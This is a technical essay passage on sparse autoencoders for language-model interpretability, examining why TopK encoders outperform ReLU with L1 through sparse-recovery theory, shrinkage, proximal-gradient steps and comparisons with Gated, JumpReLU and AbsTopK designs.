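(Makhzani and Frey quote this bound without the half, which roughly doubles the k it allows.) When all strengths are equal, the TopK condition rearranges to this formula, so its guarantee also holds only up to k = 14. The slower methods have an advantage when strengths differ, because their guarantee doesn't depend on the ratio of weakest to strongest. With five active features, TopK's guarantee no longer holds once one of them falls below about a third of the strongest, while theirs still does.

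### What happens on a typical input

The worst case requires every overlap to point in the unhelpful direction, which is unlikely among thousands of atoms. Random atoms are a fairer test. Suppose k = 32 features are active in 768 dimensions, each with strength 1. The cosine between two random atoms averages zero and has a variance of 1/768. A latent outside the support therefore has a pre-activation with mean zero and standard deviation

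$$\sqrt{32/768} \approx 0.20.$$

Active latents vary by about the same amount around 1.

The largest of 32,736 draws from a bell curve usually lies about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean, so the largest pre-activation among the 32,736 inactive latents is near 0.8. The smallest among the 32 active latents usually lies about 2.1 standard deviations below 1, near 0.6, so TopK will normally get the support wrong on such an input.

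The cut-off that leaves exactly 32 latents is about 0.75. At that cut-off, three or four false latents displace the same number of true ones, so TopK still finds roughly 28 of the 32 features. By the same rough arithmetic, it typically finds every feature up to about k = 20, far beyond the k = 2 that the guarantee covers for random atoms. Unequal feature strengths cause more errors. A feature half as strong as the others has a pre-activation centred on 0.5 and would fall below the cut-off about nine times in ten.

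Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal (2008), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery*, proved a version of this for random atoms. Their simplest method keeps the k atoms with the largest absolute correlation with the input, which is TopK apart from the treatment of signs. Without noise, it finds the whole support with a probability that approaches one as the problem grows, provided that

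$$d > \frac{8}{r}\, k \ln(n-k),$$

where r is the smallest squared strength divided by the average squared strength. The lasso, which solves a new L1-penalised problem for every input, needs only about $2k\ln(n-k) + k + 1$ dimensions. For k = 32 equally strong features and 32,768 atoms, these come to about 2,660 dimensions for TopK and 700 for the lasso. GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions lie between the two.

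The exact numbers are only a rough guide, because the results describe very large problems and the TopK figure is sufficient but perhaps not necessary. The comparison also gives no reason to prefer the ReLU SAE, which, like TopK, encodes each input in a single pass. In some ways the result favours TopK. Fletcher and colleagues show that, when the noise level and r are fixed, any method, however slow, needs a number of dimensions that grows as k log(n − k). The number needed by a single pass followed by TopK grows at the same rate, so it is greater only by a constant factor, though that factor can be large at low noise.

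Simulations by Xu and colleagues show that keeping the k largest responses can recover most active features even when k is too large for a coherence guarantee. They built inputs in 64 dimensions from 128 random atoms, gave every active feature a strength of 1 and added a little noise. No dictionary of that size has a coherence guarantee beyond k = 6. At k = 12, keeping the 12 largest responses to the true atoms missed only 2.3 of the 12 features on average, compared with 10.9 for an unrelated random dictionary. At k = 4, the true dictionary missed 0.35. The failure of the guarantee at k = 32 therefore means only that this kind of proof can't explain TopK's success, and is no evidence that TopK fails there.

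### From choosing features to learning them

So far the encoder has had the true dictionary, but an SAE has to learn it. Makhzani and Frey connected encoding to dictionary learning through an older algorithm, iterative thresholding with inversion. The algorithm estimates a support by keeping the k largest entries of a vector, fits the strengths on that support by least squares, and then uses the remaining error to improve the estimate. If it starts from an empty code, its first estimate is the set of the k largest entries of $W^{\top}x$, which is what a TopK encoder with tied weights computes. The autoencoder stops at this first estimate and replaces the least-squares fit with a gradient step that adjusts the atoms and the strengths together.

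They then argued that one guess must be enough. Their reasoning was that as training converges and reconstruction error goes to zero, the TopK encoder must be finding the support, so the learned dictionary must be incoherent enough for their theorem to apply. This doesn't follow, because the theorem shows only that low coherence is sufficient for success, and the simulations above include many successes without it. Low error also doesn't show that the support is the true one, as Gao and colleagues' k = 1 example shows. And for an SAE with 32,768 atoms in 768 dimensions and k = 32, no dictionary meets the theorem's condition.

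Xu and colleagues' method for learning a dictionary adds a penalty on overlaps between atoms, rather than relying on training to produce incoherence by itself. At k = 12, the dictionary it learned missed 3.8 features on average, while one learned by K-SVD, a standard method built around a slower solver, missed 7.4. Some of that gap may come from K-SVD learning worse atoms, but the result suggests that a dictionary should be learned to suit the single-pass encoder. A TopK SAE trains its dictionary and encoder together but has no explicit penalty on overlap.

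A justification would also have to prove that the true dictionary minimises the training loss. It does if the atoms are perpendicular, because it then reconstructs every input perfectly. If the atoms overlap, interference distorts their estimated strengths even when the encoder selects the right atoms. In the random example with k = 32, using the true dictionary and its transpose leaves about 4% of the input's squared length unexplained, so a different dictionary might achieve a lower loss.

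In *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017) studied a ReLU autoencoder with tied weights, squared error and no sparsity penalty. They proved that in a small neighbourhood of the true dictionary, the expected gradient becomes negligible as the dictionary grows. Gradient descent that starts there would barely move. But a gradient that is small throughout a neighbourhood doesn't single out the true dictionary within it, and a point with a small gradient needn't be a minimum. Their evidence that the true dictionary is a minimum came from simulations with 100 dimensions, up to 4,096 atoms and extremely sparse inputs, with about two active features at most.

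The clearest early result on reaching the true dictionary is for an algorithm similar but not identical to SAE training. In *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015) alternate two steps. The first encodes each input with one matrix multiplication and a fixed threshold, and the second moves the atoms to reduce the reconstruction error. They proved that the atoms converge geometrically towards the true ones, up to a small remaining error. However, every atom has to start within a distance of order 1/log d of the true one, and the algorithm needs a separate procedure, which compares pairs of inputs, to find those starting atoms. An SAE normally starts from random atoms. The proof also limits k to roughly √d divided by a logarithm, and for d = 768, √d is only about 28 before the division.

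### Whether the theorems favour TopK

The coherence argument establishes a gap between the true pre-activations and the false ones. Any rule that cuts inside the gap finds the right support, whether it keeps the k largest values or compares each value with a threshold. Papyan and colleagues show this for hard thresholding, which leaves surviving values unchanged as JumpReLU does, and for soft thresholding, which for non-negative codes is the same as a ReLU with a negative offset. Without noise, both rules find the support under the same condition, $(2k-1)\mu < a_{min}/a_{max}$. Only the bound on the error in the strengths differs, and it is larger for soft thresholding by an amount that depends on the threshold.

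The other early results don't favour TopK either, because most of them concern alternatives to it. Arora and colleagues use a fixed threshold and show that it finds the support with high probability even when the atoms are slightly wrong. If the support is also random, k can grow almost in proportion to the number of dimensions. Their proof assumes that a feature's strength is as likely to be negative as positive, which lets interference cancel. It therefore doesn't transfer directly to an SAE, whose latents are never negative. Rangamani and colleagues assume non-negative strengths and prove that a ReLU layer with a suitable offset finds the support with high probability. Their proof requires k times the coherence to shrink towards zero as the dictionary grows. For k = 32 in the GPT-2 example, that product is at least 1.14.

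*On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (Arpit, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) also treats ReLU encoders and non-negative codes, but it bounds the average error over all latents instead of requiring the encoder to identify the exact set of active latents. Low average error is a weak standard for a very sparse code. If 32 of 32,768 latents should be 1 and the rest 0, an encoder that always outputs zero has an average error of only about 0.001.

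TopK might have a real advantage over a threshold because it depends only on the relative strengths of the features within one input, while a threshold depends on their absolute strengths. But to select exactly the active features, k must match their number. If an input has 20 active features and k is 32, TopK includes 12 false latents even when a wide gap separates the active features from the rest (unless the false latents' pre-activations are negative and a ReLU removes them). If 40 are active, TopK misses at least eight.

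Which of these matters more depends on real activations, for which the classical assumptions look doubtful. The wide range of latents per token in BatchTopK SAEs is at least weak evidence that the number of active features isn't constant. Overlaps may not be random either, which could make interference less of a problem or more of one. Two features that never occur together can share almost the same direction without causing many encoding errors, as long as their other neighbours differ, so a real model could fit in more features than the calculations above suggest. But related features may well both overlap and occur together, in which case interference would add up instead of cancelling. Nobody has the true dictionary of a language model, so we can't yet check which case is more common.

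## The view that TopK wins by avoiding shrinkage

The usual explanation for TopK's success is that it avoids the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. Gao and colleagues offered this explanation in 2024, and researchers still cite it. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which uses SAEs to study reasoning in language models, gives it as the reason for choosing TopK.

The account is right that L1 shrinks latent values and TopK doesn't. But correcting the values of a trained ReLU SAE closes only part of the gap with TopK. Shrinkage also can't explain why anyone would prefer TopK to the other rules that avoid it.

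### How the penalty shrinks a value

Take a single latent whose atom v has unit length, and an input x = av, where a is the positive strength of the feature. If the latent has value z, the reconstruction is zv and the squared error is (z − a)². With the L1 penalty added, training minimises

$$(z-a)^2 + \lambda z \quad \text{over } z \ge 0.$$

The slope of this expression is 2(z − a) + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ/2. If a is below λ/2, the slope is positive for every allowed z, so the best value is zero. Together,

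$$z^{*} = \max\left(a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\right).$$

The penalty therefore lowers every active value by the same amount, λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 3 gets a latent value of 2.5, and a feature of strength 1 gets 0.5. Weak features lose a larger share of their strength, so the ratio between these two latents is five to one instead of three to one.

The same formula holds for each latent separately when the atoms are perpendicular. When they overlap, the shrinkage varies with the overlap. If two active atoms have a cosine of c, each value falls by λ/(2(1 + c)), which is λ/3 for a cosine of 0.5 and λ for a cosine of −0.5.

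Tuning λ can't remove the shrinkage, because in the formula λ/2 is both the cut-off below which a latent stays off and the amount subtracted from every latent that stays on. Lowering λ to reduce the shrinkage therefore also lets in more latents. An L0 penalty avoids this because it adds a fixed λ to the loss for each active latent, whatever its value. The best choice is then to keep the full value a when a² exceeds λ and to drop the latent otherwise. TopK also keeps the full value, because once it has chosen the latents, only the squared error remains, and that is lowest at z = a.

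If shrinkage were the only problem, it would be easy to fix. With perpendicular atoms, one could train an ordinary ReLU SAE and then add λ/2 back to every active latent. So one can test this account by correcting the latent values of a trained ReLU SAE and measuring how much of TopK's lead disappears.

### Correcting the values after training

Gao and colleagues ran this test. They passed inputs through each trained SAE and recorded which latents were active. Then they held that set and the decoder fixed, and adjusted only the values of the active latents to minimise the squared error, keeping them non-negative.

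The values rose on average in the ReLU SAEs but showed no tendency to rise in the TopK SAEs, where the adjustments were also smaller. This is good evidence that L1 had shrunk the values and TopK had not. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) found the same pattern in a toy model.

The adjustment noticeably reduced the reconstruction error of both kinds of SAE and improved the language model's predictions when it ran on the reconstructions. TopK can benefit even without a bias because interference makes some values too high and others too low. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar effect in a parameter-saving design with a top-k encoder, where solving for the best values by least squares improved relative error by 0.024. That comparison is slightly less clean than Gao and colleagues' test because the two methods chose supports that overlapped by only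 about 82%.

But the adjustment closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK. The adjusted values are close to the best possible for the given latents and atoms, so the rest of the gap must come from which latents fire, the directions of the atoms, or both. The earlier six-number example could not show these effects because both rules kept the same two latents and used the same atoms.

### Gated SAEs

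Two months before the OpenAI paper, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) addressed shrinkage differently and ran a similar test in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They observed that an encoder both detects which features are present and estimates how strong they are. The L1 penalty is useful for detection because something has to keep the code sparse, but it only adds error to the estimates of strength.

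Their Gated SAE therefore computes two numbers for each latent:

$$\pi = W_{gate}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{gate}, \qquad m = W_{mag}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{mag}.$$

The latent fires only if π is positive, and its value is then max(m, 0). The two matrices share their directions. Each row of $W_{mag}$ is the matching row of $W_{gate}$ multiplied by a learned positive factor, so the design needs few extra parameters. With this sharing, a Gated SAE computes exactly what a JumpReLU SAE computes, with a threshold for latent i of

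$$\theta_i = b_{mag,i} - e^{r_i}\, b_{gate,i},$$

where $e^{r_i}$ is the learned factor.

As with JumpReLU, the decision to fire provides no gradient, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues apply the L1 penalty to the positive part of π instead. The penalty alone would push every π down, so they add a second reconstruction task in which the decoder has to rebuild the input from the positive parts of π:

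$$\mathcal{L}_{Gated} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max(\pi_i, 0) + \|x - \hat{x}_{frozen}(\max(\pi, 0))\|_2^2.$$

The penalty still shrinks π, but the SAE uses π only to decide which latents fire. The last term can train the gate but can't change the atoms, which are frozen in that term. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues let the term change the atoms too, performance dropped. This suggests that a penalised code works badly for learning atoms as well as for estimating strengths.

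"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" compared Gated SAEs with ordinary ReLU SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. A Gated training step takes up to 50% more compute, so the ReLU SAEs had 50% more latents to compensate. In typical settings, the Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for comparable fidelity. Human raters also judged the interpretability of 342 latents without knowing which SAE each came from. They scored the Gated ones slightly higher on average, but the difference was too small to show that Gated latents are more interpretable.

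To measure shrinkage, Rajamanoharan and colleagues calculated how much all of an SAE's reconstructions should be scaled up or down to minimise the error. (Checking whether reconstructions are shorter than the inputs wouldn't work, because imperfect reconstructions are shorter on average even without shrinkage.) The Gated SAEs' reconstructions needed almost no rescaling, while the ReLU SAEs' needed scaling up, and by more as the penalty grew.

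They then tested whether removing the shrinkage explained the improvement. They took a trained ReLU SAE, froze the directions of its encoder and decoder, and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent's value. This gave the old SAE the same architecture as a Gated SAE and removed the shrinkage, but it produced only a small part of the Gated SAE's gain. Most of the gain had to come from better directions in the encoder, the decoder or both. The experiment used only the one-layer model, so removing shrinkage could account for a different share of the gain in a large model, but the finding agrees with Gao and colleagues' result.

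In another experiment, they discarded the encoders and used a slower greedy search to choose dictionary directions for each input, which let them compare the dictionaries alone. The Gated dictionaries had a small but real advantage at most sparsity levels. However, the best ReLU dictionary, from an SAE with about 99 active latents, was comparable to the best Gated dictionary, from an SAE with about 20. The Gated encoder also came closer than the ReLU encoder to matching the search. So a good deal of the gain probably comes from choosing latents better, which the shrinkage account doesn't cover.

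The result for the ReLU dictionary also suggests that a weak L1 penalty does little harm. An SAE with 99 active latents has a weaker penalty than one with 20. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a low penalty and then applying TopK or a threshold sometimes worked better than training with a higher penalty to reach the same sparsity. The harm may come mostly from making the penalty strong enough to produce all of the sparsity.

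### Other rules that avoid shrinkage

Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs all avoid shrinkage. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes the conflict between sparsity and accurate values as the motivation for the newer designs in general. This shared advantage can explain why researchers abandoned ReLU with L1, but not why many then chose TopK.

The comparisons fit this reading. In the main OpenAI comparison, TopK was only comparable to Gated. It beat ProLU, but that isn't a fair test of the shrinkage account, since Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that ProLU's training doesn't address the problems of L1. Shrinkage also can't explain the ranking of BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU in SAEBench, because none of the three has an L1 penalty. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) treats BatchTopK and JumpReLU as equally state of the art.

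Removing the L1 penalty also doesn't remove every distortion from sparsity. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) consider a signal with two parts, one along a single direction, like a cue word that appears in most reasoning text, and the other spread over many perpendicular directions. If the second part has total strength b and covers m directions, its strength along each is around b/√m. As m grows, most of these strengths fall below λ/2 and the L1 penalty sets them to zero. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected recovered energy of the spread-out part shrinks exponentially with m, and they prove an analogous theorem for TopK. Their model is deliberately simple and assumes a perfect dictionary, but it shows that a sparsity rule can preserve the surviving values accurately and still lose most of a feature.

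### Whether the penalty damages the dictionary

In a stronger version of the account, shrinkage matters mainly during training. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) suggests that shrinkage may cause ReLU SAEs to learn different and less faithful features, but does not test this. If so, correcting the values after training would not fix the features, which would explain why both corrections recovered so little.

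The cleanest test would add an L1 penalty while keeping the TopK selection rule the same. Delisle and Tan (2026) did this for a different purpose in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 64 on a middle layer of GPT-2, using four penalty strengths from 0 to 0.3 and five random starting points for each. Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.3 lowered average L0 from 64.00 to 63.47 but did not make reconstruction worse, as the share of variance left unexplained went from 0.1394 to 0.1387. This share excludes the single direction with the most variance, which would otherwise dominate the measure.

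This result counts against the idea that any L1 penalty spoils a dictionary. It doesn't show that the penalties ReLU SAEs use are harmless, because TopK was already providing the sparsity and the added penalty turned off only about half a latent per input. A decisive test would need a penalty about as strong as the one a ReLU SAE needs to reach the same L0.

The penalty also had the benefit of making the most important latents more consistent across training runs. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions, then checked whether the top 50 had close matches in SAEs trained from other starting points. The share with close matches rose from 6.4% without the penalty to 94.9% at its highest strength.

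They trace the problem to a few extremely large activations, which can put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. TopK can reconstruct that direction with one aligned atom or with several partly aligned atoms whose sideways components cancel. Both give zero error if the number of latents allows, so the reconstruction loss doesn't favor either, but an L1 penalty favors the single atom. To reach a length of 100, one aligned atom needs a value of 100, while two atoms tilted 60 degrees to either side need 100 each, which doubles the penalty. In practice, the penalty didn't replace the partly aligned latents with a single aligned one. Partly aligned latents still made up 73% of the top 50, but most now recurred from run to run.

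Delisle and Tan found a similar split between designs. These are the percentages of top-50 latents with a match in another run, for four of their eight models:

| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 100.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 86.0 | 98.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.0 | 90.0 | 75.0 | 63.0 | 95.0 |

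The table shows that the size penalty was doing something useful besides shrinking values, at least in models with very large activations. A latent that recurs in every run could still be wrong, so the table isn't evidence that ReLU SAEs find truer features.

Experiments with known features also suggest that the dictionary's directions are the larger problem. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) generated activations from known features and tested SAEs on combinations of features that were absent from training. They replaced the SAE's encoder with FISTA, a solver that computes a new code for each input, but kept the SAE's dictionary. This didn't close the gap to the best achievable recovery. When they gave FISTA the true dictionary instead, it recovered the features almost perfectly at every scale they tested, even though it minimises squared error plus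 an L1 penalty and so shrinks values too.

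## The view that TopK is the right step for sparse coding

FISTA, the solver that recovered the features almost perfectly when it had the true dictionary, repeats one simple update with added momentum. An SAE encoder looks a lot like the first round of that update. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the encoder from the update and shows that if a code may have at most k active latents, the update takes exactly the form of TopK.

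The view that TopK is a step in solving the sparse coding problem itself seems more promising than the shrinkage explanation. The derivation is correct, but it gives no reason to prefer TopK over JumpReLU, and a single step doesn't account for the overlaps between atoms that make sparse coding hard.

### One step of the proximal gradient method

Fix the dictionary and take one input. Sparse coding looks for the non-negative code that minimises

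$$\|x - b_{pre} - W_{dec}\,z\|_2^2 + \lambda R(z),$$

where R is a penalty on codes that aren't sparse. The proximal gradient method improves a code in two moves. The first ignores the penalty and shifts the code so as to reduce the squared error:

$$u = z + W_{dec}^{\top}(x - b_{pre} - W_{dec}\,z).$$

The second brings the penalty back by looking for a sparser code close to u, namely the code z′ that minimises

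$$\|z' - u\|_2^2 + \lambda R(z').$$

The function that turns u into this new code is the proximal map of the penalty.

If every latent starts at zero, the method's first move gives $u = W_{dec}^{\top}(x - b_{pre})$, the vector of pre-activations p in an SAE whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. The proximal map acts as the sparsity rule σ. Zhu and colleagues then train the encoder's matrix and offset without constraints, so the learned step can come closer to the full solution than the untrained one.

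Different penalties give different rules:

| Penalty on a non-negative code | Result of one step from zero | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | $\max(p_i - \lambda/2,\ 0)$ | ReLU with a shift |
| L0, the number of active latents | $p_i$ if $p_i > \sqrt{\lambda}$, otherwise 0 | JumpReLU with one shared threshold |
| No cost up to k active latents, infinite cost beyond | The k largest $p_i$, with any negative ones set to 0 | TopK |

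Zhu and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, so their λ is half the λ used here. Their shift of λ and threshold of √(2λ) become λ/2 and √λ in this notation.

The first two rows repeat the single-latent calculation from the discussion of shrinkage, applied to each latent separately. The TopK row needs its own proof because the limit of k ties the latents together. Let S be any set of at most k latents that may be active. The distance to minimise splits into two sums:

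$$\|z - p\|_2^2 = \sum_{i \in S}(z_i - p_i)^2 + \sum_{i \notin S} p_i^2.$$

Inside S, the best non-negative choice is $z_i = \max(p_i, 0)$. It costs nothing when $p_i$ is positive and $p_i^2$ when it is negative. The total is therefore

$$\|p\|_2^2 - \sum_{i \in S} \max(p_i, 0)^2.$$

TopK, with the extra ReLU that Gao and colleagues used, keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, along with any negative values. The result is the k-sparse, non-negative vector closest to the pre-activations. This doesn't establish that it is also the best code for the input.

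### What the derivation explains

Zhu and colleagues say their result gives "a principled explanation" for why JumpReLU and TopK outperform ReLU. They associate ReLU with an L1 penalty whose weight goes to zero, so the penalty does almost nothing to make a code sparse. JumpReLU and TopK correspond to L0 penalties that do not vanish.

This understates what the ReLU SAE can do. It has a learned offset, and a negative offset produces the shift in the first row of the table, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in their proof. The comparisons that made TopK popular also matched the methods on L0, so the ReLU SAEs in them were as sparse as the TopK ones.

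When all three rules are matched for sparsity and given the same pre-activations, they keep the k largest, and only the L1 rule shrinks them. The derivation therefore adds little to the shrinkage account, which explained only part of TopK's lead.

The derivation also gives no reason to choose TopK over JumpReLU. JumpReLU penalizes the number of active latents and TopK limits it, but for any single input some threshold makes them agree. They differ slightly in how they respond to the length of the step. The step above has a fixed length, but the usual guarantee that the method converges requires a much shorter one when atoms are crowded together, at least 43 times shorter for 32,768 atoms in 768 dimensions. Shortening the step scales all the pre-activations equally, so TopK keeps the same latents, but the pre-activation a latent needs to survive JumpReLU rises by a factor of at least 6.5.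 An SAE that learns its thresholds can compensate for this, so I wouldn't expect it to matter much in practice.

Every non-decreasing function of a single number is the proximal map of some penalty, so researchers could derive almost any activation function applied to each latent in this way. Being a proximal map therefore does little to distinguish TopK. The argument for TopK has to rest on L0 being the right thing to limit and on one step being enough.

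### Three atoms in a plane

One step is enough if the atoms are orthonormal. Write G for the table of cosines between atoms, $W_{dec}^{\top}W_{dec}$. For unit-length atoms, the squared error of a code is

$$\|x - b_{pre}\|_2^2 - 2\,p \cdot z + z^{\top} G\, z.$$

A single step from zero in effect replaces G with the identity matrix, which treats every pair of atoms as perpendicular. When they are perpendicular, minimising the distance to p is the same problem as minimising the squared error, and TopK solves it exactly. When atoms overlap, TopK is guaranteed to find the best code for every input only if k = 1, since a single active latent has no other active latent to overlap with.

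TopK can select a feature that is absent from the input, even with only three atoms in two dimensions. If the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), and the input is (1, 1), made by the first two features at strength 1, then the pre-activations are 1, 1 and 1.4. The third atom has the highest pre-activation although its feature is absent, because it points roughly between the other two and picks up some of each.

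With k = 2, TopK keeps the third atom and one of the two that are tied. If it keeps the first, the reconstruction is

$$1.4\,(0.8,\ 0.6) + 1\,(1,\ 0) = (2.12,\ 0.84),$$

and the squared error is 1.28. The two true atoms would have given an error of zero. (Breaking the tie the other way gives 0.72.)

The squared error of this code is 1.28. Treating the atoms as perpendicular would give −0.96, which is impossible for a squared error. The difference of 2.24 comes from the overlap between the two chosen atoms, which makes the reconstruction include much of the same input twice. With k = 1, TopK would have kept only the third atom, and the error would have been 0.04, which is 32 times smaller.

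Repeating the step reduces the error to 0.50, 0.18 and 0.06 over the next three rounds, and then further towards zero. But the method settles on the second and third atoms, with values 0.25 and 1.25, which rebuild (1, 1) exactly without the first feature. This ambiguity arises partly because the example is in a plane, where any two independent directions can reach every point if their weights may be negative. Such coincidences are rarer in higher dimensions.

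A trained SAE wouldn't necessarily make the same mistake, because it can learn encoder weights that differ from its atoms and lower the scores of latents that are often wrongly selected. But its success then depends on the weights it learns, which the proximal derivation doesn't describe.

### AbsTopK

Zhu and colleagues use the derivation mainly to question the requirement that latent values be non-negative. Limiting the number of active latents doesn't require non-negativity. Without that requirement, the same proof gives a rule they call AbsTopK, which keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs.

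The motivation for AbsTopK is that some concepts may run in two directions. If "male" and "female" lie at opposite ends of one axis, an ordinary SAE needs two atoms pointing in opposite directions to represent them, while an AbsTopK SAE can use one atom with a positive or negative value. In one example from the paper, a latent is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

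They trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on two layers each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most sparsity levels. They also scored the SAEs on six measures from SAEBench, for 48 comparisons across the eight layers. AbsTopK came first in 40, tied in one and lost seven. It won every comparison on removing spurious correlations and on targeted probe perturbation, and its losses were spread over the other four measures.

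Steering gave similar results. Zhu and colleagues used SAE latents to steer Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B towards safer answers and measured how much general knowledge the models kept. AbsTopK beat TopK and JumpReLU on both safety and retained knowledge in all four settings. It performed about as well as difference-in-means, a simple supervised method that subtracts the average activation on one set of labelled examples from the average on another.

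These results suggest that ordinary TopK isn't the best rule even by the logic of the derivation. But the comparison gave AbsTopK one advantage. A latent that can take either sign can replace two ordinary latents with opposite atoms, and all the SAEs had the same number of latents, 16 for each dimension. A TopK SAE with twice as many latents would have been a useful control. The values of k were also large, about a tenth of the activation's dimensions (256 for Qwen3-4B).

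Zhu and colleagues trained no ReLU SAE, so their experiments don't test the claim about ReLU. JumpReLU scored higher than TopK in 39 of the same 48 comparisons, usually by a few hundredths or less. These margins are too small to support a strong conclusion, but they don't suggest that TopK is the better of the two L0 rules.

### The amortisation gap

If one step is too few, an encoder that stops there produces a worse code than the best sparse code for the same input. Researchers call the difference between the two codes the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough to compute the best code and trained well enough to do so.

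In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved that an SAE encoder consisting of one linear map followed by a ReLU can't recover all sparse codes exactly, even when the inputs determine them. The proof applies to inputs built from at most K active features, where K is at least two and there are more features than dimensions.

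The original proof covers only ReLU, but a short version of the argument also covers TopK and JumpReLU. Suppose features i and j are both active. If latent i survives and keeps its pre-activation, its value is its response to atom i times the strength of feature i, plus its response to atom j times the strength of feature j. This equals the strength of feature i at every combination of strengths only if the response to atom i is one and the response to atom j is zero. Any two features can occur together, so the same must hold for every pair. The matrix of responses, $W_{enc}W_{dec}$, would then be the identity, with rank n. Its rank can't exceed d, which is smaller than n, so no such encoder exists.

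The theorem uses a very demanding standard, which requires exact values on every possible sparse code. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it doesn't conflict with earlier proofs of approximate recovery on most inputs. An encoder can fail this standard and still choose the right latents, as TopK does whenever the coherence bound holds. A least-squares fit on those latents would then recover the exact values. So for TopK, the theorem establishes a gap in the values but not necessarily in the support.

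The limits on purely linear readouts also do not apply to TopK, which starts with a linear map but adds a nonlinear ranking step. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a layer whose width grows almost with the square of the number of active features, while sparse optimisation needs a width that grows only in proportion to that number, up to a logarithmic factor. In an example from Barin-Pacela and colleagues with a million features, 100 of them active, the linear readout needs about 20,000 dimensions and the sparse method about 920. For random atoms, TopK can find the support with a width that grows at the slower rate.

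O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on small synthetic problems with 16 features, eight dimensions and three active features per input. They scored each method by the average correlation between the true features and the latents matched to them. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, an encoder with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. With the true dictionary fixed but the codes unknown, the best method started from the SAE's code and then optimised it for each input. When the methods had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, sparse coding beat the SAE by about 10% on each. The gap was slightly bigger in a larger test with known codes, 1,000 features and 200 dimensions.

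They also trained three encoders on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,896 latents. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each of 500 latents per method, and a second copy used the explanation to predict where the latent would fire. The median score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer, compared with about 0.6 for the ordinary SAE. This is some evidence against the worry of Bricken and colleagues that a stronger encoder would find unnatural features, though the language model doesn't necessarily use a latent that is easy to describe.

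An iterative solver, which should have had the smallest gap, also scored only about 0.6. O'Neill and colleagues blame poor tuning. Every SAE in these experiments used a ReLU, so none of the figures measures the gap for TopK.

### Better codes from the same dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests on new combinations of features, which included TopK, suggest that the encoder isn't the main problem. In a three-feature version, the first feature appears only with the second during training, but appears with the third in the test. An encoder that has learned to treat the first two as a pair will encode the test inputs incorrectly, while a solver that starts from scratch on each input doesn't learn that pairing.

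But the solver did little better than the encoder when it used the SAE's dictionary, even if it started from the SAE's code, because the learned atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions and a better code can't correct them.

If a full solver gains little over the encoder on the same dictionary, the accuracy of the coding step can't be what limits performance, at least on these data. That counts against the view that TopK succeeds by taking the right step. Accuracy could still matter during training, because the dictionary learns from the encoder's codes, and bad codes early on might produce bad atoms that no later solver can repair.

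One comparison supports this. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also ran a classical method that uses FISTA to compute the codes while it learns the dictionary. With 100 features, ten of them active, and 47 dimensions, its average correlation with the true features rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98 once it had 1,000 training examples. The SAEs didn't match this however much data they had. But accurate codes weren't enough with 5,000 features. The classical method's atoms then had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and it recovered the features about as badly as the SAEs.

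They also used SAE dictionaries as starting points for the classical method, and only the TopK dictionary gave it a clear head start. This result favors TopK, but the proximal derivation doesn't predict it, since by that derivation the JumpReLU dictionary should work equally well.

The classical method had only a small advantage on real activations. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, classifiers trained on the classical codes averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for TopK codes and 95.6% for the raw activations. These tasks don't withhold known combinations of concepts, so they can't show whether the failure on new combinations carries over to language models.

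### Explaining away

The single step leaves out what statisticians call explaining away, in which evidence for one cause of an observation lowers the probability of another. For example, wet grass might be due to rain or to a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, even though the grass is as wet as before.

In the three-atom example, the third atom at a value of 1.4 accounts for most of the input. Subtract its contribution and measure again, and the score of the first atom drops from 1 to −0.12, while that of the second drops from 1 to 0.16. A greedy method that works this way would take the second atom next and finish with an error of about 0.014. TopK keeps using the original scores. (Matching Pursuit SAEs build this subtraction into the encoder.)

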